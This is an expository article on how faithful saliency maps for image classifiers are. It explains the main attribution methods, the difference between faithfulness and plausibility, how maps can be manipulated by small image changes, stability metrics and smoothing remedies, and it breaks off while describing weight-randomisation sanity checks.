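# Testing whether saliency maps tell the truth about image classifiers

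## What does a saliency map claim, and when is it faithful?

A saliency map, or attribution map, is meant to explain a single decision by an image classifier. If the classifier labels a photograph "dog", the map gives each pixel or region a score for how much it contributed to that label. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map, with the highest scores brightest. Researchers developed these maps because modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why one image was labelled "dog" and another "wolf". A clinician may use a map to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may use one to find the misleading feature behind an error. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives both as cases where an explanation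 that is wrong about the model does harm, because the clinician relies on the wrong grounds and the developer repairs the wrong thing.

An image reaches the classifier as a long list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. From this list the network computes one raw score for each class it knows. That raw score is the logit of the class, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer. Write $x$ for the image and $S_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

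$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Every probability depends on all the logits, so the probability of "dog" can rise just because the logit of "cat" fell. Many maps therefore explain the logit rather than the probability.

### How the maps are made

The oldest of the maps in common use is the gradient map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with the simplest possible classifier, a linear one, whose logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. There the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives of the logit. The map is their size:

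$$M_i(x) = \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

For colour images, they kept the largest of the three values at each pixel. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. A tiny change to a bright pixel would move the logit a lot.

Gradient maps tend to look like speckle. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative itself jumps about at very small scales. They shifted an image by an amount too small for a person to see, and the derivatives at a single pixel changed markedly along the way, though the network classified every image on the path correctly. Their remedy was to add random noise to the image $n$ times and average the maps:

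$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The maps looked best with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's range of values, and they hardly changed beyond about 50 samples. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that averaging the gradients with their signs intact gives exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the classifier's function. SmoothGrad therefore describes how the network behaves in a neighbourhood of the image. Some versions take absolute values before averaging, and their result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

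Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's own value gives another map, input times gradient:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. It therefore estimates the effect of removing a pixel rather than changing it slightly. But a pixel always has some value, so removing it means putting something in its place, such as black, a blur, noise, or an infill painted by another program. Choosing this replacement value, which many papers call the baseline, is a difficulty throughout the subject. Here the replacement value is zero, which can make the map miss important pixels. Smilkov and colleagues imagine a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black has the code 0, the product is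 zero all over the ball, so the map can never highlight it.

The gradient has a further weakness, which the product inherits. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The function climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both maps give the input no credit, although without the input the output would have been 0 instead of 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients all along the straight line from a replacement image $x'$ (usually black) to the real one:

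$$IG_i(x) = \Delta_i \int_0^1 g_i(x' + t\Delta)\, dt, \qquad \Delta = x - x'$$

Here $F$ is the output to explain, $g_i$ is its partial derivative with respect to pixel $i$, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two images, so that $t = 0$ gives the replacement image and $t = 1$ the real one. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the input a score of 1, which is the whole change in $F$. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. A computer can approximate the integral with 20 to 300 evaluations of the gradient.

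*Grad-CAM* (2016) works deeper inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, or feature maps, $A^k$, each with high values where some learned pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the logit over each grid of $Z$ cells to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids, and drops whatever is negative:

$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{i,j}}$$

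The result is as coarse as the grids, and software stretches it to the size of the photograph.

Other methods never look inside the network. Occlusion slides a patch across the image and records, at each position $p$, how far the score falls: $S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus p})$, where $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image with the patch replaced. *RISE* (2018) hides many random parts of the image at once. It draws thousands of random masks $M$ from a coarse grid, enlarges and shifts them, multiplies the image by each, and computes

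$$a_i = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]}\, \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M) \cdot M_i\big]$$

where $f$ is the classifier's score and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows what this comes to once one ignores the soft edges of the masks: the average score over all the masks that keep pixel $i$.

LIME also hides random parts of the image, then fits a linear model to the classifier's scores, giving more weight to masked images that are closer to the original. The model's coefficients form the map. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. A feature's share is the change it makes when added to the features already present, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 factorial possible orders, so in practice SHAP estimates the average by sampling. Layer-wise relevance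 propagation starts with the output score and works backward through the network, dividing the total each layer receives among that layer's inputs. Attention rollout applies to transformers, networks that cut the image into patches and use attention weights to mix information between them. It multiplies the attention weight matrices of successive layers and doesn't use a class score, so it produces the same map for every class.

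### One function, several correct maps

The simple function $f = x_1 + 3x_2$ shows how much these methods differ. At the point $(4, 1)$, its output is 7.

| Map | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 1 | 3 | change in output per unit of change in the input |
| Input times gradient; occlusion with 0 | 4 | 3 | output lost if the input becomes 0 |
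| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 4 | 3 | share of the rise from 0 to 7 |
| Integrated Gradients from (3, 0) | 1 | 3 | share of the rise from 3 to 7 |
| RISE, each input kept half the time | 5.5 | 5 | average output when the input is present |

The gradient ranks $x_2$ first, 3 to 1, while input times gradient ranks $x_1$ first, 4 to 3. Both rankings are correct. Adding one unit of $x_2$ raises the output three times as much as adding one unit of $x_1$, but $x_1$ contributes more of the 7 because its value is larger. Integrated Gradients can give either order, depending on the replacement value.

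Attributions can differ more once inputs interact. In Sarpong and Commey's example, the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly when measured from $(0, 0)$ but gives it all to $x_2$ when measured from $(1, 0)$. Two reasonable rules can also disagree when they use the same replacement value. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at $(1, 3)$ and measured from zero, Sundararajan and colleagues show that their method, Integrated Gradients, gives $x_1$ all the credit because it is the input that limits the output, while the Shapley rule gives each input half. They call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

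Trained models show the same spread. Krishna and colleagues, whose results Sarpong and Commey summarise, compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Given the arithmetic above, this low figure does not prove that any method was wrong about the model. But it means that a user who picks one method and reads its map as "the important pixels" has chosen between differing explanations, often without knowing it.

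### Faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes heat maps as claims about which parts of an input are more relevant than others to the model's decision. A map is faithful to the extent that its claim matches what drives the model's output. The paper is about language systems, but work on images uses the same definition.

Shanklin and colleagues note that a list of scores can be read as a forecast of how the output will change, as a ranking, or, through its highest entries, as a selected set. Even the selected set can be read in more than one way. Suppose a network answers "dog" whenever it finds either a dog's head or a dog's tail. In a photo that shows both, the head alone is enough for the answer, but covering the head doesn't change the answer because the tail is still visible. A map that marks only the head is therefore right about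 what is enough for the answer but wrong about what the answer depends on. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria of faithfulness in a common form and proved that any two of three well-known ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Two of the eight do so on the toy function. Infidelity reads the scores $\phi$ as a forecast and measures the squared error of that forecast over a set of perturbations $I$:

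$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [S(x) - S(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

If we lower one input at a time by 1, the gradient's scores (1, 3) predict both changes exactly, so its infidelity, the average squared error, is 0. Input times gradient has scores (4, 3), which predict a change of 4 for the first input when the true change is 1, so its infidelity is 4.5. Faithfulness correlation instead replaces each input entirely and measures how well the scores correlate with the resulting drops. With 0 as the replacement value, the drops are 4 and 3, so input times gradient has a correlation of 1 and the gradient has −1, the worst possible result. The two metrics rank the methods in opposite orders, so a paper's choice to report only one of them in effect determines which method looks better.

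Anyone who calls a saliency map faithful has to say what it is faithful relative to. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a definition that does this and isn't specific to text. An attribution is faithful for a given model, family of interventions and tolerance if it meets two conditions. First, its scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance. Second, the interventions must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training, or that its developers prepared it for in training. The second condition is hard to meet for photographs. Few classifiers have trained on pictures of dogs with a black square in place of the head, and a network's response to such a picture may reveal little about how it processed the original.

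Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees, and they call a perfectly faithful explanation a "unicorn". A map compresses a complicated computation into one number per pixel, so it must lose information, and anyone who looks hard enough will always find an input where it misleads. The useful question is how faithful a method is for particular models and kinds of image.

### Plausibility

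Plausibility is how well a map agrees with what a person expects to matter. It is easy to mistake for faithfulness because the two coincide whenever the model works the way the viewer expects. Suppose most of the dogs in a training set stood on lawns, and the network learned to label images "dog" when they contain grass. A faithful map would highlight the grass and look wrong to viewers, who would more readily accept an unfaithful map that highlighted the dog.

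In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) consider the four combinations of a sound or flawed model with a sound or faulty saliency method. When the bright region lies on the object, either the model and the method are both sound, or the model is flawed and a faulty map conceals the flaw. When the bright region lies elsewhere, either the model or the method has failed, and the viewer cannot tell which. A person who judges the map by its looks reaches the right conclusion only when both are sound.

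Much of the early support for saliency maps was evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, and used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a public contest, with an error of 46.4 per cent against the winner's 29.9. This was a respectable result for a network trained without boxes, but it measures how well the maps find objects. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of two rival methods, where "coherent" meant, for example, that the highlights fell on the object and not the background. A faithful map of the network that relies on the lawn would fail that standard, because its highlights would fall on the background.

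More careful user studies have the same problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights do not explain how the model reached its answer. Asking people whether a map is faithful does not work either, because anyone who knew would not need the map. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, and give the example of a judge who believes the reasons shown beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

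In recent experiments on trained models, the two properties did not always go together. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studies training procedures that use explanations to steer a model away from shortcuts, which are features that happen to go along with the right answer in the training data. Procedures that constrained the maps directly made them more plausible, but the largest reductions in reliance on the shortcut came mainly from a different procedure, and only where the shortcut was separable from the object. More plausible maps did not imply less reliance on the shortcut, or vice versa.

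### Why there is no answer key

For an ordinary network, there is no correct map to compare a saliency map against. A photograph's labels record what is in it, and a box drawn around a dog records where the dog is, but neither records what the network used. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that writing down each pixel's true contribution would require already knowing the model's internal reasoning. Smilkov and colleagues could not even rule out that the speckle in raw gradient maps is accurate, and that pixels scattered across the image are central to the network's decision.

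Not understanding the network is only part of the problem. We know everything about the function $x_1 + 3x_2$, but we still can't say which input matters more until we define "matters". Similarly, a complete understanding of a classifier would let us answer each question about which inputs matter, but we would still have to choose which question to ask.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose axioms over experiments for a related reason. In every empirical test they could think of, a bad result might come from the attribution method, from a model that behaves badly, or from the artificial images the test creates, and they saw no way to separate the three. Their axioms are conditions that any attribution method should meet, such as giving the same map for two networks that compute the same function. These axioms exclude some methods, but Integrated Gradients satisfies them with either a black or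 a grey replacement image, and the two maps can differ. Proving that a method satisfies the axioms therefore doesn't establish whether a particular map fits what its user wants to know.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, note that ground truth is rarely available outside synthetic settings, so researchers use several partial substitutes. In a stability test, the experimenter changes the image so little that the model's output barely changes, and checks whether the map changes. In a randomisation test, the experimenter replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, or trains it on shuffled labels, and checks whether the map changes as it should. Sarpong and Commey stress that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. Removal tests take away the pixels that a map ranks highest and track the model's score, as deletion scores do.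 Other experimenters plant a feature in the training images, so that they know whether the model has reason to use it, and check whether the maps find it. Experimenters can also measure the model's behaviour without any map, for instance on ImageNet-9, which swaps the background behind a fixed object, and then check whether the maps match the measurement.

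## How much can a map change when the image barely changes?

A stability test compares the saliency maps for two nearly identical images that get almost the same output from the classifier, so it can be run without knowing what the correct map is. Researchers call a map fragile if it changes a great deal between the two images. With a fragile map, a user could get a different explanation of the same decision depending on which image they were given.

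### Moving the map while keeping the answer

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, ran this test on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. A small network called SqueezeNet had classified all of them correctly. For each image $x$ with map $I(x)$, they searched for the small change $\delta$ that moves the map furthest:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \text{ and the same label}$$

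$D$ measures the difference between two maps, and the condition on $\delta$ keeps every colour value within $\epsilon$ of where it started. The largest $\epsilon$ tested was 8, on a scale of 0 to 255. The search takes 300 small steps in directions that increase $D$, then keeps the image with the largest $D$ among those that still have the original label. One version lowers the scores of the pixels that scored highest in the original map, and another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible. A third concentrates the scores in a region chosen beforehand. In a photograph of a lorry, this third version moved the highlights to a cloud above the vehicle, while the network still labelled the image "trailer truck".

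The search worked on gradient maps, on Integrated Gradients and on DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to change. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried random noise instead of a search, shifting every value in the image up or down by 8. On average, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image would share about 2 per cent, so the maps still overlapped more than chance would predict, and their overall shape survived. Random noise therefore seems enough to upset the exact ranking of pixels, but moving the whole bright region elsewhere in the image took a deliberate search.

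The model's output can stay almost the same while the saliency map changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, altered a photograph of a dog until its gradient map looked quite different. The network's probability for "bull mastiff" went from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

It is even possible to choose the new map in advance. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, picked a target map $h^t$ and used gradient descent to find an altered image that minimises

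$$\|h(x+\delta) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\, \|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the map and $g$ is the network's vector of outputs for all classes. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second holds the outputs still. They did this for six attribution methods, with 100 ImageNet images for each, on a network called VGG-16. A picture of a dog acquired the map of a cat, and another picture acquired a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". No classification changed, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results. The search does need the network's weights, so an outsider who can only submit images could not run it in this form. Someone who controls the training can also produce a model whose maps mislead, as *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows.

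### A constant added to every image

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, devised a test in which the model's behaviour does not change at all. A unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds its weights and $b$ is a constant called the bias. Add the same vector $m$ to every image and subtract $w \cdot m$ from the bias, and the two changes cancel:

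$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

All later layers receive the same numbers in both networks, so the new network gives each shifted image the same output as the old one gave the original. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the map should stay the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

The function $f = x_1 + 3x_2$ from the previous section has an output of 7 at $(4, 1)$. If we add 10 to both inputs and subtract 40 from the function, the output at $(14, 11)$ is $14 + 33 - 40$, which is also 7. The gradient is $(1, 3)$ in both cases, but input times gradient changes from $(4, 3)$ to $(14, 33)$, so the input with the larger score is now $x_2$ instead of $x_1$.

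Kindermans and colleagues used a network with 98.3 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a set of white handwritten digits on black. They lowered every pixel value by 1, so black went from 0 to −1 and white from 1 to 0. The gradient maps were identical for the original and shifted images. Input times gradient changed because the white strokes now had the value 0, so the product was zero on the digit. Layer-wise relevance propagation also changed. Integrated Gradients changed when its replacement image was all zeros but not when it was black, because the value of black had shifted with the rest of the image. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it was averaging.

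They then replaced the uniform shift with a faint hand-drawn cat, calculated to appear in the map of a particular digit. The cat appeared in the maps from input times gradient, relevance propagation, and Integrated Gradients with either replacement image.

These failures occur because the meaning of zero changes. When zero means white instead of black, a method that replaces pixels with zero estimates the effect of painting a pixel white rather than black. Both estimates can be right. Integrated Gradients would have produced the same map even with the cat added to the input if the cat had also been added to the replacement image, because the method depends only on the line between the two images and the gradients along it. So the test mainly catches replacement values that nobody chose on purpose. This matters in practice because software routinely rescales pixel values before a network receives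 them, and zero may then stand for a shade of grey.

### Why a small step can turn the gradient

The searches by Ghorbani and Dombrowski exploit something else, which a function of two inputs is enough to show:

$$f = x_1 + 0.01 \sin(1000\, x_2)$$

The second term is a fine ripple that never adds or takes away more than 0.01, so changing $x_2$ alone can move $f$ by at most 0.02. But the ripple is steep, with a slope of $10\cos(1000\,x_2)$. At $x_2 = 0$ the gradient for $x_2$ is +10. At $x_2 = 0.003$ it is −9.9, though $f$ has moved by only 0.0014. A gradient map that discards signs would not show this reversal, but it would still change between these points. At $x_2 = 0.0016$, about halfway, the slope is −0.3, so the score of $x_2$ has dropped from ten times that of $x_1$ to less than a third of it.

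How fast a gradient changes depends on the second derivatives. If $H$ is the matrix of all second derivatives of the logit $S$ (the Hessian), then for a small change $\delta$

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

For a linear model, $H$ is zero, so the gradient map is the same for every image. In the ripple, the second derivative reaches 10,000.

Dombrowski and colleagues give this a geometric form. All the images with exactly the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface is flat, an image can slide along it without any change in the gradient's direction, and where it is curved, the direction turns. For the ripple function this surface is a wavy line. Between $x_2 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0.00314$ the gradient turns by almost 170 degrees, although $f$ is the same at both ends. For a network with smooth activations, they prove the bound

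$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby, $d$ is the distance measured along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. $\beta$ is a parameter of the softplus function, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, a rounded version of ReLU that gets closer to ReLU as $\beta$ grows. With ReLU, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, where the curvature is infinite. The distance along the surface can also be much longer than the straight line. On the ripple it is about 0.02, compared with 0.003 in a straight line, so $d$ can be large even for two nearly identical images. The proof covers only gradient maps, but experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues suggest the same for relevance propagation and similar methods.

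The number of pixels matters too. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a single unit $S = g(w \cdot x)$ and move each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The sum $w \cdot x$ then changes by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which grows as pixels are added, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large effect. But a single unit cannot reorder a map, because its gradient is always a multiple of $w$. Reordering takes several units whose slopes change by different amounts. In a single unit, the direction that changes the map most also changes the output most, but in deeper networks these directions differ. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between them for 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and described the directions as orthogonal. This would explain how a change to the image can alter the map a lot while barely affecting the output.

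Averaging gradients along a path partly protects Integrated Gradients. Measured from $(0, 0)$, it gives $x_2$ a score of $0.01\sin(1000\,x_2)$, which never exceeds 0.01 in size because the gradient's positive and negative values along the path cancel. This is consistent with Ghorbani and colleagues finding its maps the hardest to change of the three methods, although the cancellation was evidently incomplete in a real network.

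### Putting a number on it

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed max-sensitivity, the largest change in a map $\phi$ that any image within distance $r$ can produce:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had earlier divided the change in the map by the change in the image, which gives a local Lipschitz estimate:

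$$L(x) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \frac{\|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|}{\|y - x\|}$$

For the gradient of the ripple function at $x_2 = 0$, with a radius of 0.003, max-sensitivity is 19.9. The ratio is 19.9 divided by 0.003, or about 6,600, and a slightly shorter step makes it larger. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps at every crease, so the ratio can be infinite. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores are bounded, which is one reason Yeh and colleagues prefer it. Nobody can check every nearby image, so both numbers come from a limited search or a random sample. If the search or sample misses the worst case, the numbers are too low, so a method tested only with random noise may look more stable than it is.

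Neither number alone shows that a map is good. A map that gives every pixel the same score for every image contains no information, yet its max-sensitivity is zero, the best possible value. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which tests heat maps on a detector of AI-generated pictures, included constant maps as controls. On 184 images, the three gradient-based methods had max-sensitivities of 0.91 to 1.09, against 0.00 for the controls, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 changed their pixel rankings almost arbitrarily. The controls also had lower infidelity, the error in predicting how the output responds to changes in the image, at about 1.1 to 1.2 against 3.31 for Integrated Gradients. The infidelity result is more damaging because a constant map should not be able to predict those responses. The most stable real method was attention rollout, which does not use a class score.

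### Is the method at fault, or the model?

Ghorbani and colleagues attributed the fragility to the network rather than concluding that the maps were wrong. A gradient map gives the network's slope at one image, and the slope really is different at the altered image. Their explanation clearly holds for the ripple function, where +10 and −9.9 are both correct slopes.

But the slope may not be what a user wanted to know. At $x_2 = 0$ the gradient gives $x_2$ ten times the weight of $x_1$, but that describes changes of up to about a thousandth. For any change larger than 0.02, $x_1$ has the greater effect, since $x_2$ cannot move $f$ by more than 0.02. A clinician who asks why a scan was labelled malignant is presumably not asking about changes too small to see. The unstable map is accurate about how the model responds to tiny changes, but it is a mistake to read it as an account of the decision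 at a larger scale. Sarpong and Commey similarly place the tension between being faithful at a single image and being faithful on average over its neighbourhood, rather than between faithfulness and stability as such.

According to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which of the two a user should want depends on the user's purpose. They imagine a classifier that responds to the object and, in some images, also to background noise. A developer looking for bugs needs the map to show that noise. Someone who wants to learn about the subject of the images needs to see the features that the model uses consistently, and may reasonably want a map that is more stable than the model.

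The defence of the gradient does not apply to every saliency method. LIME fits its linear model to patches of similar pixels, and when Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added noise to an MNIST digit, LIME's maps changed drastically while the class probability hardly changed. They attributed this sensitivity to the patches, which are part of LIME, not the classifier. Overall, they found LIME and SHAP less stable than the gradient-based methods. But both were stable on a linear classifier and erratic on a small neural network, so their stability also depends on the model.

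In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) show that the effects of the model and the explanation method on a map's stability are hard to separate. They used two variants of Grad-CAM to produce maps for three chest X-ray classifiers before and after a further stage of training, including only the 2,430 images that all three classified correctly both times. They then scored the overlap between the bright regions of the earlier and later maps from 0 to 1.

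| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

InceptionV3 looks like the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 does with Grad-CAM++. The network changed here while the image stayed the same, so some of the change in the maps may correctly reflect the extra training. Still, a developer who reported only one method could name either network as the more stable by choosing which method to report. The same objection applies to any claim about stability under noise that rests on a single method.

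### Making maps more stable

The oldest remedy is to average the gradient over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz constant of the averaged gradient is at most the largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. More noise gives a steadier map, and the bound does not depend on the number of pixels.

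On the ripple function, averaging the gradient over noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ gives practically zero for $x_2$ and 1 for $x_1$, whatever the starting image. If the software takes absolute values before averaging, $x_2$ gets 6.4 instead. Both maps are now stable, but $x_1$ ranks higher in the first and $x_2$ in the second.

In the tests by Yeh and colleagues, smoothing usually did not make maps less faithful. On ImageNet, it roughly halved the max-sensitivity of input times gradient, from 1.16 to 0.59, and infidelity fell slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24. On CIFAR-10, max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15 while infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94. They also prove that smoothing can reduce infidelity, provided the map varies much more than the function it describes. Yet the ImageNet map they constructed specifically to minimise infidelity, which had by far the lowest at 0.04, was also the least stable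 in the comparison, with a max-sensitivity of 1.33. Stability and faithfulness can therefore improve together, but a map's stability is a poor guide to its faithfulness.

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a smoothing method that follows from their bound. They replace ReLU with softplus, with $\beta$ around 1, when computing the map, but keep ReLU for the classification itself. This takes one pass through the network, compared with 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad. The method recovered the original maps from manipulated images, and searches aimed directly at the smoothed maps had much less success. For a one-layer network, they prove that it amounts to SmoothGrad with unlimited samples. The drawback is that the map comes from a slightly different network than the one that classified the image.

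Others change the classifier itself. For a one-layer model $H(w \cdot x)$, where $H$ now stands for the activation function, the gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$, and a change $\delta$ in the image can alter it by at most

$$\sup_z |H''(z)| \cdot \|w\|^2 \cdot \|\delta\|$$

So a developer can make maps more stable by reducing the curvature of the activation function or the size of the weights, the two quantities that *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) identifies as governing stability. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) used softplus to reduce the curvature and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to reduce their size. It also tried penalizing the Hessian directly. All three methods made maps more robust. Computing the Hessian exactly usually takes too much computation. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) did so only for three tabular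 datasets, and proposes training that protects the ranking of the top features instead. The 2026 paper combines training on deliberately altered images with smoothing of the network's internal feature maps. These methods address the cause of the instability if it really belongs to the model. But they produce a new classifier, so they don't help someone explain a decision the old one has already made.

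The largest recent gains in measured stability come from Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. Their method, ERIG, follows the same path as Integrated Gradients from a black image to the real one. At each step it divides the change in the output among the pixels, using the weights

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

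where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$. A small $\tau$ gives nearly all the credit to the steepest pixels, and a large $\tau$ spreads it evenly. On a network called ResNet101, with 50 random changes to each of 100 images, max-sensitivity was 0.69 for Integrated Gradients, 0.14 for SmoothGrad and 0.000086 for ERIG.

That is an improvement of about 8,000 times over Integrated Gradients, but much of it comes from scale. ERIG spreads its credit thinly, so its scores and the differences between them are small. Myana and colleagues also report a relative measure, which divides the proportional change in the map by the proportional change in the image. On that measure Integrated Gradients scores 30.3 and ERIG 1.07, which is still a big gain, by a factor of 28. Raising $\tau$ for more stability has a limit, though, because the weights become equal and the map approaches the useless constant one.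 Myana and colleagues chose a $\tau$ of about 3, where their other measures peaked. On tests that remove or restore pixels in order of their scores, ERIG led the strongest rival by only 0.44 per cent on average, and they warn that stability alone does not guarantee faithfulness.

None of these methods promises anything about a particular pixel in a particular image. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, do provide such a guarantee, and it works with any attribution method. They first reduce the map to two values, 1 for the top $K$ per cent of pixels and 0 for the rest. Then they repeat this on many copies of the image with random noise of size $\sigma$. If a pixel receives the same value in more than a share $\tau$ of the copies (here a threshold of at least one half), they certify it as important or unimportant. Otherwise they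 abstain. With a confidence set in advance, the value of a certified pixel cannot change under any alteration of the image whose total length is below

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Earlier certificates covered only a similarity score for the map as a whole, which a few unstable pixels could drag down.

Anani and colleagues certified 12 methods on five ImageNet networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE best balanced three measures: the share of pixels certified, how well the map located the right picture in a grid of several, and how much the classifier's confidence fell when the certified pixels were removed. The last two measures are necessary because a map that always marked the top half of the picture would have every pixel certified.

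The guarantee applies to the smoothed, two-valued map, not the heat map a user normally sees, and it covers only small changes to the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.15 and $\tau$ is 0.75, the radius $R$ is about 0.1, measured over the whole image. A change of 8 levels out of 255 in every colour value of a 224 by 224 picture, the size that Ghorbani and colleagues used, has a length of about 12, which is more than a hundred times $R$.

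## Does the map depend on what the network learned?

A map that gives every pixel the same score is perfectly stable because it doesn't depend on the image. It doesn't depend on the network either, which we can detect by keeping the image fixed and changing the network. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change once that learning is gone. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests based on this idea. One randomizes the network's weights, and the other trains a new network on randomly assigned labels.

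### Randomising the weights

The weight test starts with a trained network, an image and its map. The experimenter replaces the weights of the top layer, which computes the logits, with random numbers and makes the map again. The experimenter then randomises the next layer down as well, and so on, until the layer that receives the pixels is also random and nothing the network learned is left. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. Adebayo and colleagues also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes instead of digits. In a variant of the test, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

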